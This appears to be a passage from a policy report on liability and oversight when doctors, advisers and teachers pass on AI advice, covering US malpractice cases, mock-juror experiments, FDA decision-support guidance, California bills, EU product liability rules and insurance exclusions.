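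A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" might not be an adequate warning. In *Blackburn v. Shire U.S., Inc.*, a drug case, the Alabama Supreme Court answered questions from a federal court and said that the duty to warn doctors can include telling them how to reduce a risk. It also said that a patient can win by showing that better instructions would have changed the doctor's testing, even if the doctor would still have prescribed the drug. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its model makes unit conversion errors might have to tell doctors to recalculate doses.

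### The Alabama heart-screening case

The best-known US decision on relayed software advice is *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, which the Alabama Supreme Court issued in May 2023. Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a family clinic for heart screening in 2015, after his father died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran a series of tests under licence from HeartWise, a Texas company. HeartWise's staff entered the results into its software, which labelled each result normal or abnormal.

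The report classed Sampson's heart ultrasound as normal. A doctor at the clinic reviewed it, and a nurse practitioner then told Sampson, according to his mother, that he had a clean bill of health. He died 17 days later of an inherited heart condition. The doctor later testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound images before Sampson died. The software had used only measurements taken by the clinic's technician.

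Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. The trial judge dismissed the whole case, and the Supreme Court then reinstated part of it.

| Claim | HeartWise | Clinic | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Dismissed | Revived | Revived |
| Fraud, over the advertising | Revived | Dismissed | Not made |

The developer, HeartWise, escaped liability only partly because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, which is the reason given in the second of Bettelheim's articles. The licence made diagnosis and the interpretation of scans the clinic's job, but the court accepted that HeartWise was responsible for entering the data correctly and for the accuracy of the software's rules. The widow had not alleged a mistake in either and had no evidence of one. Her own cardiology expert blamed the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through a programme designed for people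 in their 50s.

The fraud claim survived because HeartWise's website might have helped persuade Sampson to go to the clinic. The court did not decide whether the advertising was false. It revived the negligence claim against the doctors because they had never asked the trial judge to dismiss it, so the decision does not establish that they were careless.

The justices discussed neither AI nor the learned intermediary doctrine. If an LLM gave a wrong dose, the patient could claim that the software itself was wrong, which Sampson's widow did not claim. A licence that leaves decisions to doctors might not defeat that claim.

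Even so, these rules could leave an injured patient unable to win a lawsuit against anyone. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* argues that clinicians are very unlikely to catch most of an AI's errors in daily practice, and that negligence is hard to prove if even experienced clinicians miss them. In the mammogram experiment described earlier, very experienced radiologists failed to correct more than half of the AI's wrong suggestions. A patient harmed by such an error might lose a case against the radiologist, because most other radiologists would have missed it too, and against the developer, because the radiologist was supposed to catch it.

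### Why malpractice law has favoured usual care

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, worked out how existing law would treat a doctor who follows or rejects an AI's advice. In their example, an AI recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be usual or unusual, and right or wrong for her. The table gives the likely result if there are only two possible doses and the wrong one harms her.

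| AI's advice | Doctor follows it | Doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, right for her | No harm | Harm, probably liable |
| Usual dose, wrong for her | Harm, probably not liable | No harm |
| Unusual dose, right for her | No harm | Harm, probably not liable |
| Unusual dose, wrong for her | Harm, probably liable | No harm |

The doctor is likely to be liable in only two of the eight outcomes. In both, she gave an unusual dose that did harm, and her liability doesn't depend on what the AI recommended. The safest course for her is therefore to give the usual dose and treat the AI's advice as confirmation when it agrees. MedTech Dive's summary of the article notes that patients would then lose the benefit of an AI that is better than usual practice.

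The table also shows that when the AI wrongly recommends the usual dose and the doctor passes that advice on, the harmed patient probably has no claim. The threat of a lawsuit therefore does little to make doctors question AI errors that look like ordinary practice.

These results could change as AI becomes part of ordinary practice. A doctor could then be liable for rejecting good but unusual advice, and could defend following bad advice by showing that competent colleagues would have done the same. Medical Economics (2025) describes focus groups with 18 US and European surgeons, who did not yet see AI as part of the standard of care, though many expected that to change. The change may be slow, because courts often protect doctors who follow a practice that a respectable minority of the profession still accepts.

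### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Jurors may not apply the law as Price and colleagues describe it. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this with the same cancer example in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In March 2020 they recruited about 2,000 US adults and gave each person one of four stories. The AI recommended either the usual 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The doctor's choice harmed the patient in every story. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

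*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with US adults in 2023 and extended it to Germany, where judges rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table shows the average ratings.

| AI's advice and doctor's response | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German doctors | German adults |
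|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Usual dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |

In 2020, participants rated doctors who accepted the unusual dose about half a point above those who rejected it. In the later samples the two ratings did not differ clearly. If participants had cared only about usual care, they would have rated the doctors who rejected the dose higher, so they seem to have given doctors credit both for usual care and for following the AI.

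Every patient came to harm, so a doctor who accepted the AI's advice passed on an error, and one who rejected it overruled good advice. On the whole, US adults judged passing on the error to be more reasonable. The difference may be shrinking, though. When the AI recommended the usual dose, US adults rated rejecting its advice 1.90 points below accepting it in 2020, but only 0.71 points below in 2023. Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern was the same in both years.

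Neither experiment had a group in which the doctor worked without AI, so neither can show whether jurors judge a relayed AI error more leniently than a doctor's own. Participants also gave ratings rather than verdicts and heard no expert witnesses.

A study by Bernstein and colleagues in *NEJM AI* did include a comparison without AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 people read about two lawsuits against radiologists, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed chest abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it made mistakes. The table shows most of the results for the brain bleed.

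| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Radiologist missed the bleed, no AI | just over 56% |
| AI missed it too | 50% |
| AI missed it too, and participants learned how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
| AI found it, and the radiologist disagreed | 72.9% |

When the radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had found, the share of participants who sided with the patient was about 17 percentage points higher than when there was no AI, and about 23 points higher than when the AI had missed it too. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the lung cancer. Participants who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to side against a radiologist who had disagreed with the AI.

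The AI's agreement may also have protected the radiologist, but the evidence for this is weaker. If the five groups were about equal in size, the 6-point difference between having no AI and having one that missed the bleed could be due to chance. If the effect is real, patients are less likely to win against a doctor who repeats an AI's mistake.

In a 2026 follow-up by Bernstein's team, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that an AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug. Some participants were told that the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, and others that the radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. According to Penn State, nearly 75% of the single-reading group found that the radiologist had failed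 in the duty of care, compared with 53% of the two-reading group.

Both radiologists reached the same wrong conclusion, so participants were rewarding the process. Their judgments do not show whether the process makes patients safer. In the heart-sound experiment described earlier, committing to an answer first did not help overall. A second reading also takes time, a trade-off Bernstein acknowledges in an interview with AJMC (2026).

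### Incentives for doctors

Juries see only the cases in which overruling the AI turned out badly. Suppose a radiologist dismisses 1,000 AI alarms and is right about 980 of them. Those 980 patients have no reason to sue. If the other 20 all sued and juries decided as participants did in the brain bleed case, she would lose about 15 cases, compared with 11 without the AI. She could avoid all 15 by ordering another scan for everyone the AI flags. That would be a small burden on her, but 980 patients would get a scan they did not need.

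Bettelheim reports that Bernstein is concerned radiologists will practise this kind of defensive medicine. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were already wary of the legal risk when their own assessment differs from an AI's recommendation. There seems to be no study of whether this fear changes how doctors treat patients.

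When the AI recommends something unusual, the traditional rules instead discourage a doctor from following the advice, because the doctor may be liable if it does harm. In the terms used earlier, fear of overruling the AI lowers relative self-reliance, and fear of following it lowers relative AI reliance. A doctor who responds to both fears will accept ordinary-looking AI advice and ignore unusual advice, without checking whether either is right.

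Careful checking protects a doctor by preventing some injuries, but few injuries lead to a claim. A chart usually looks the same whether the doctor spent five minutes or five seconds checking the AI's answer. If a careful doctor and a careless one make the same mistake, a jury cannot tell them apart unless the hospital keeps a record of the checking. The follow-up experiment suggests that such a record would help the careful doctor. It could also help the careless one, since a log of two readings does not show how closely anyone looked at the scan.

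Stanford's AI institute, HAI, suggests that hospitals and clinicians may be more likely to be liable when a tool has a person in the loop, because the error may involve how that person used it. A developer could reduce its legal risk by requiring a doctor's approval, even if doctors rarely catch the errors. HAI also suggests that an opaque model that performs poorly may attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, since lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm. These incentives are part of the background to the American Medical Association's campaign for legal protection for physicians.

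### Financial advisers and teachers

Using AI does not reduce a financial adviser's duties. US investment advisers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and brokers must have a reasonable basis to believe a recommendation is in the customer's best interest. In 2024 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokers, reminded firms that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool. An adviser who passes on a portfolio an AI recommended without understanding why it suits the client may breach these duties, even if the AI's advice is usually good.

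A client generally has to show a loss to win compensation. The loss is obvious if an AI puts too much of a retired client's money into shares and the market falls, but a young client whose savings it keeps too safe may never notice one. Advisers therefore have more reason to fear lawsuits over risky advice than over overly cautious advice, although the models in the comparisons described earlier tended to be too cautious. Customers of US brokers usually have to take disputes to arbitration, where panels seldom explain their decisions, so other advisers may learn little about the AI's mistake even from a successful claim.

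Pupils can almost never win a lawsuit over bad teaching. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a young man who had finished high school with the reading ability of a much younger child sued the school district. A California appeals court rejected the claim. It found no workable standard for judging teaching, noted that many things outside school affect how well a child learns, and worried about a flood of lawsuits. Courts in other states have nearly always agreed.

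A pupil who learns false chemistry from an AI-written worksheet has no realistic claim for the lost learning. If the worksheet leaves out a safety step and the pupil is burned, the family could sue for the injury, because schools have a duty to keep pupils reasonably safe. A private school or tutoring company could also face a claim for breaking a specific promise in its contract. But pupils would not have a case over the content that auditors found missing from AI-written lesson plans.

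### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply from 9 December 2026 to products newly placed on the market. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on a company's servers. Whether software counts as a product is still an open question in the United States. Under the directive, a patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. Courts can order developers to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively hard to prove, courts can also presume it when the patient shows that it is likely.

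Two provisions matter especially for relayed advice. A developer's liability to the patient is not reduced because someone else, such as a doctor, also made a mistake, though the developer may be able to recover part of the money from the doctor. A contract cannot exclude that liability either, so a licence like HeartWise's, which left patient care to the clinic, would not protect a European developer whose software was defective. The patient would still have to show a defect, which Sampson's widow did not try to do.

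It is unclear whether a chatbot's wrong answer counts as a product defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction. The court ruled under the old product liability directive that wrong advice does not make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive also treats information as distinct from products. A developer could argue that its chatbot's answer is only information, like the column. A patient could reply that producing answers is what the software does, so a dangerous answer means the software is unsafe. The patient's argument seems stronger for a tool sold to calculate doses than for a general chatbot.

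The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help a client who lost money on an AI-written portfolio. Doctors remain liable under each country's own negligence rules, and *Beyond Automation* notes that the new framework's practical effect will also depend on how countries implement it.

### Insurance

In practice, a professional's insurer often pays the compensation, unless the policy excludes the claim. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for US insurers, has offered general business liability clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. General liability policies usually don't cover professional mistakes, which are insured separately. But the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader AI exclusion that can also apply to professional liability policies. An adviser whose policy has that exclusion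 might have to pay a claim over an AI-assisted recommendation herself.

There seems to be no public count of how many medical malpractice policies contain such exclusions. Price and colleagues advised physicians to ask their insurers how they cover AI, according to AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. A doctor who uses an unapproved chatbot has particular reason to ask.

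Developers can also buy insurance and accept liability themselves. Digital Diagnostics has done this for its system that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor's interpretation. If the system is wrong, the company cannot argue that a specialist should have caught the error. Developers of tools that only advise doctors have less reason to do the same.

Insurance exclusions for AI use could also make AI errors harder to trace. If a professional could lose her cover for using AI, she has a reason not to record that she used it. Without that record, she may find it harder to prove that she checked the AI's answer, and her client may never learn that there is a developer to sue.

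## Whether oversight should target professionals, employers or developers

Many people harmed by AI advice that a professional passed on never sue, because they never find out what went wrong. Regulators can instead set rules before anyone is harmed, for the professional who relays the advice, the employer who supplies the tool or the developer who builds it. Some rules of each kind already exist.

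### Professionals

Professionals are easier to hold to account than employers or developers. A licensing board can suspend a professional's licence, her name is on the prescription or the brief, and she has met the client. If an AI recommends doxycycline for a patient's rosacea, she may be the only person who knows both what the AI recommended and that the patient is pregnant. A rule that applies to her also covers her use of any AI tool, including a chatbot on her own phone.

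Professional bodies have mostly placed responsibility on the professionals who use AI. In 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license US doctors, recommended that physicians who choose to use AI accept responsibility for responding appropriately to its advice. In Formal Opinion 512, issued the same year, the American Bar Association told lawyers to understand their AI tools reasonably well and to verify the output as much as the tool and the task require.

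The FDA also relies on the professional. Under a 2016 law, decision support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information such as patient records and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement, not replace it. And it must be intended to let her independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

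FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives examples of where the line falls. In the table, each tool on the right is a variant of the one on the left.

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA still regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
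| Predicts the risk of a future heart attack or similar event | Predicts the risk for the next 24 hours |
| Proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings | Analyses the scan itself |

Every tool on the left can give a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA is lenient about this when only one option is clinically appropriate, but an AI can be wrong about whether only one is. The FDA's January changes let more products reach the market without its review, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026). It isn't clear that requiring lists would be safer, though. In the experiment with 101 radiologists described earlier, the list of five diagnoses led to more errors than a single diagnosis.

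The fourth condition is a bigger weakness. The FDA recommends that developers explain how the software works, what data it relies on, how it performed in clinical studies and what is unknown about the patient. It says some developers may need to test usability, but it does not generally expect evidence that clinicians catch the software's errors. Physicians in the CORA study could read the passages behind each answer, but wrong advice still often misled them.

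The guidance takes automation bias into account. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. But urgency here depends on the task, and a doctor with a full waiting room may have just as little time to review the software's reasoning for a routine decision.

California accepts a professional's review in place of a warning to the patient. Since January 2025, clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health have had to tell them so and explain how to reach a human (*State Member Board Briefs*, 2025). Neither requirement applies if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message (California Legislature, *AB-3030 Health care services*, 2024). This gives clinics a reason to have a provider read every message. But the law does not define "read and reviewed", so a quick glance may be enough.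 In a post on LexBlog, a law firm mentions concerns that the exemption could give patients a false sense of security, and advises clinics not to let review become a formality.

Whether the exemption protects patients depends on how many errors the reviewer catches and how much attention patients pay to notices. If a notice would halve the wrong messages that patients act on, the reviewer has to catch more than half of the errors to do better than the notice. If patients would ignore the notice, a reviewer who catches any errors is an improvement.

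### The case against relying on the professional

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making faulty tools seem safe to adopt. Overseers in government may be officials with no personal duty to the individual, so his argument does not fully apply to doctors and lawyers. But the FDA's exemption follows the pattern he describes, since the prospect of a clinician's review is part of the reason the FDA does not examine the software.

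In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) studied accidents including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the system, even if the operator had little control over it. The LearnLM tutors could end up in this position, because a tutor with several chats at once would be responsible for every message even though the company decided how many chats to assign.

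Both arguments are stronger for some errors than for others. The lawyer in the *Leiske* case could have found the invented quotations by opening the decisions he cited, and a doctor can compare a dose with the hospital's drug reference. It is fair to blame professionals who skip checks like these. But a radiologist can catch a wrong mammogram category only by reading the whole mammogram again, and nobody can look up an omission they don't already suspect. A duty to review mainly ensures that someone can be blamed for these errors, and does less to prevent them.

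California came close to limiting when defendants can blame clinicians for harm involving AI. CalMatters notes that state law already prevents developers and users of AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A bill, AB 2575, would also have barred the defence that the clinician's failure to override the AI was a "superseding cause", a later event that ends the defendant's responsibility. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) says that under the April version, developers and hospitals could still have argued that the clinician shared the fault. The bill would also have stopped employers from punishing clinicians solely for overriding or relying on the software.

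Unions sponsored the bill. National Nurses United argued that it would stop developers and employers from easily evading accountability. Opponents included hospitals, technology groups and the state's medical association. A coalition of health and business groups warned that it would overwhelm clinicians with disclosures and create perverse incentives. The California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* also objected that the bill would have prevented hospitals from acting against a worker even when a patient was harmed. That objection seems overstated for the April version, which left intact clinicians' duty to meet the standard of care.

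In the California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026), the bill's opponents told senators that health providers use AI only to assist with care, not to make care decisions. This is right in a legal sense, but the clinicians in the planted-error experiments also made the final decisions themselves, and wrong advice still changed what they decided.

The governor vetoed AB 2575 on 30 September and signed AB 1979, which protects clinicians' judgement. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that the protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm did not become law.

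### Employers

Green proposes putting the burden on institutions. Before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify the decision and show evidence that its plan for human oversight works. For most professionals, the equivalent institution is the employer, which chooses the tools, sets the workload and can compare results across many clients.

Suppose 100 doctors at a hospital each ask an AI ten questions a day, and 1% of the answers are wrong. Each doctor gets a wrong answer about once every ten working days. If she catches a third of them, she notices one about every six weeks, which is too rarely to tell whether the tool is getting worse. Together the doctors get about ten wrong answers a day, so the hospital would learn of about three a day if it collected their reports.

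Employers can also change how professionals respond to a tool. At Penda's clinics, showing clinicians red alerts made little difference until managers started coaching them.

US brokerage firms already have a general duty to supervise. *GenAI*, from the 2026 report by FINRA, the US brokerage regulator, states that their supervisory systems must be reasonably designed whatever technology they use. It suggests that firms test AI tools for accuracy, store prompts and outputs, record which version of a model they used and when, and have people check the outputs regularly. If a firm later discovered that one version had put retired clients too heavily into shares, it could use these records to identify and call the affected clients, who would not have to notice the mistake themselves.

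But the records would not show how many errors advisers miss. To estimate that, someone else would have to recheck a random sample of the advice, including advice that advisers left unchanged. FINRA's suggestions are also not requirements, and FINRA warns in its report that AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can be hard to audit.

The EU's AI Act will impose firmer duties on "deployers", the organisations and professionals who use AI systems in their work. Deployers of high-risk systems must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep its logs for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for a list of uses that includes marking pupils' work and judging creditworthiness, and until 2 August 2028 for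 AI in products such as medical devices. Many of the uses described in this report will stay outside the high-risk rules, including a lawyer's use of a general chatbot to draft a brief.

California's AB 1979 also puts duties on employers. The July version, described in a second *Legislative Analysis* (2026) from the Medical Board of California, requires clinics and hospitals to take "reasonable steps" to ensure that clinicians can still exercise independent judgement when software informs their care. Employers may not use AI to do work that legally requires a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in doing it. These rules stop an employer from removing the professional altogether, but do not require proof that the professional catches errors.

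The bill's author cited the 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, in which a biased AI made clinicians less accurate, and concluded that having a human in the loop does not fully solve the problem. The experiment is a good reason to regulate AI in clinics but a weaker reason for this rule, because the clinicians were already free to use their own judgement.

### Limits of oversight by employers

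Small practices can do little of this oversight. Amoei and colleagues showed that even 20,000 cases can be too few for an audit of shared errors. A practice with 5,000 AI-assisted consultations a year would need four years to collect that many, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. A lawyer who works alone is her own employer, so a duty on employers adds no second person to check her work.

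Larger organisations can monitor riskier tools more closely. Stanford HAI (2024) recommends that healthcare organisations base their monitoring on each tool's liability risk and negotiate their licences carefully. A large hospital group can bargain with a developer over who pays for a mistake, but a family doctor usually has to accept the standard terms.

Small practices could share the work of testing AI tools. Ontario tested AI note-taking tools centrally when choosing which to buy, and a professional association or an insurer could do the same. Central tests would catch faults in the product itself, such as invented details in notes, but would be less useful for faults that depend on local conditions. Epic's updated sepsis tool, for example, needed very different thresholds across four health systems to catch the same share of cases.

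A second difficulty is that employers profit from speed, as a tutoring company would by giving each tutor who supervises LearnLM more chats. An employer that has to audit how well its staff check AI output may find that they need to work more slowly. Outside inspection or published results would make that finding harder to ignore.

Employers also cannot monitor tools they don't know about. If a hospital responds to its new duties with slow approvals and heavy logging, some doctors may go back to using chatbots on their phones.

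### Developers

A developer can fix an error once for everyone. If a model often makes mistakes when it converts doses, its developer can have it use a calculator, so that doctors don't have to learn to watch for the problem. The prompts that Lopez and colleagues tested against sycophancy would likewise protect even doctors who don't suspect they are wrong.

In the earlier worked example, the AI gets 100 questions wrong and clients act on about 55 of its errors. If the developer halved the AI's error rate and the professional still caught the same share, clients would act on about 27. Better checking could not reduce the number that far, because the professional would know the right answer to only 60 of the 100 questions. Even if she never gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one, she would pass on 40 errors and clients would act on 36. The real gain from halving the error rate might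 be smaller, because the remaining errors could be harder to spot and professionals might check less carefully.

The AMA wants developers to take more responsibility. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides liability among physicians, developers and healthcare organisations. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) summarises the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to protect patients from AI when much of its development and use is outside their control. The AMA also objects to indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, a hospital might reimburse the developer for any damages it has to pay. The patient would still receive the money, but the developer would have less reason to prevent the next error.

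In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that it also wants developers to be required to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires the use of a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for harmful errors.

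Compulsory insurance would help patients with claims against small companies that could not otherwise pay. It could also reward developers of safer products with lower premiums, but insurers would need figures on how often each product causes harm, and few such figures exist.

The AMA represents physicians, who would benefit from this protection from liability, but part of its case is strong. In its example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to check what information the AI used. Holding her liable would not prevent such an error. But if she could have caught the error in a minute, protecting her would remove one of her reasons to check.

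The protection would depend heavily on what "as intended" means. If a developer's instructions tell doctors to review every answer independently, a doctor who accepts a wrong dose without checking has not followed them and might lose the protection. The law would then mainly help careful doctors, which may be what the AMA wants, but developers could also weaken it by writing instructions that nobody has time to follow. Legislators could prevent this by asking whether a doctor with an ordinary workload could have followed the instructions.

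In June 2026, American Medical Association delegates adopted policies saying that AI should assist physicians and remain under their oversight. They also called for regular audits of the tools that health insurers use to review claims, including a new audit whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. The same safeguard would make sense for tools that advise doctors, because a hospital that has tested one version of a model knows little about how its doctors will handle the next version's errors.

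### Limits of oversight by developers

Developers don't see the patient, so if the prompt leaves out the pregnancy, the model cannot take it into account, though it could respond with a question about it. Developers also don't usually find out what happened afterwards. If the child in the meropenem example had died of her infection, Anthropic would have had a record of a question and an answer, with no sign that anything had gone wrong. Developers can fix only the errors they know about, and they depend on hospitals and doctors to report many of them.

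Hospitals generally want developers to monitor their systems' performance, because users have difficulty identifying flaws in an opaque model. Bettelheim reports that AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach to generative AI and avoid monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. The dispute is partly about cost. The AMA also asks for risk-based oversight, so it and AdvaMed may disagree more about which products are risky than about the principle. The FDA is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework, but it could apply one only to software that counts as a device.

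Stricter duties could also make AI advice worse in a way that is hard to see, because a developer that fears lawsuits over wrong answers could train its model to say less. Omissions already make up most of the severe errors in tests of medical advice, and a patient would find it harder to sue over an omission than over a wrong statement. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring developers to report both kinds of error, as Wu and colleagues did in their tests.

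Dividing responsibility among several parties can make it harder for patients to get compensation. Glenn Cohen, one of the law professors whose 2019 analysis is discussed in the previous section, warns in Medical Brief that the parties may blame each other and may have contracts that shift liability between them. A patient could then spend years finding out whom to sue. One solution is to let the patient recover full damages from any party at fault and have the parties split the amount among themselves afterwards.

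The FDA could also ask developers for better evidence before it exempts their products. If a developer relies on clinicians to catch errors, the agency could require it to test whether they do, using planted errors and a comparison group. The trial by Qazi and colleagues needed 44 doctors and six cases, and the maker of a widely used tool could easily afford a trial of that size. The test would not reproduce the conditions of a busy clinic, but it would be a better basis for an exemption than the developer's intention that clinicians will review the advice.

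### When the AI is more accurate than the professional

The rules usually leave a person in charge of the final decision, whichever party they target. If that person is less accurate than the AI, her changes could make the advice worse.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Science* in October, in which the company's AI system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

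The next table estimates what would happen if such a physician checked the AI's diagnoses, assuming that her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's and that she never gives up a right answer.

| Per 1,000 cases | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, physician right | 61 | 94 |
| AI right, physician wrong | 531 | 424 |
| Share of the AI's good advice she can reject before she does more harm than good | 12% | 22% |

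The last row refers to good advice on cases the physician would otherwise get wrong. Physicians in the CORA study rejected 36% of such advice, so a physician who did the same would make the AI's diagnoses less accurate overall. The true limits are probably lower than those in the table, because physicians do give up right answers and tend to make mistakes on the same cases as the AI.

These figures come from simulated diagnosis, and the *New England Journal* chooses unusual cases to publish. A specialist would probably do better than a generalist on cases in her own field. The study also compared the AI with physicians who did not have its advice, so it did not measure how well they would have checked that advice.

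Checking an answer can also be easier than producing it. A pharmacist who could not have made the diagnosis can still see that a dose is ten times too high. The figures are therefore a reason not to let a doctor overrule a diagnosis on a hunch, but they are not a reason to stop her from checking allergies, arithmetic or whether the AI has the right facts. They also don't count against audits by employers or tests by developers, which don't change individual answers.

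A hospital could ask doctors to give a specific reason when they reject the AI's diagnosis, such as a finding the AI did not have. It could then check which kinds of reasons turn out to be right. AB 1979 might limit how much California hospitals can require, because a doctor who must defend every disagreement may no longer feel free to disagree.

### When there is no professional

Rules for professionals and their employers do not protect the many people who now ask a chatbot directly. If those rules make professional advice slower or more expensive, they may push more people towards chatbots.

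In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues, a team led from the University of Oxford, tested how well people assess medical problems on their own. They gave 1,298 UK adults written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do, with options ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three LLMs or whatever source they would normally use at home.

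| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs given the scenario directly | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the LLMs | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people who used LLMs did no better than those who relied on their usual sources. Some left important details out of their questions, and others did not use the LLM's correct suggestion. The LLMs were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all from 2024, so the figures may well be out of date. Newer chatbots could do better, for instance by asking for missing details.

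The trial exposes a gap in the simple model of professional checking, which assumed that the AI is wrong equally often whether the professional or the client asks the question. A doctor knows which details matter, so she may get a better answer from the same AI. Suppose it is wrong on 10% of her questions and 20% of her patients' questions. At the earlier rates of uptake (90% for her advice and 60% for the AI's), patients who asked the AI directly would act on 120 wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If they went through her, they would act on 90 even if she never caught an error. The Oxford trial had no group in which a doctor used the LLM for the patient, so the size of this advantage is unknown.

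For people who use chatbots alone, most protection has to come from developers. The FDA's guidance classes software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device, even where similar software for professionals would be exempt. This could give patients more protection than their doctors get, but general-purpose chatbots have not gone through the FDA's device review. California's AB 1979 covers chatbots marketed for health, but protects only the privacy of what people tell them. Neither rule currently ensures that anyone has tested how well ordinary people can use a general chatbot to decide whether to call an ambulance.
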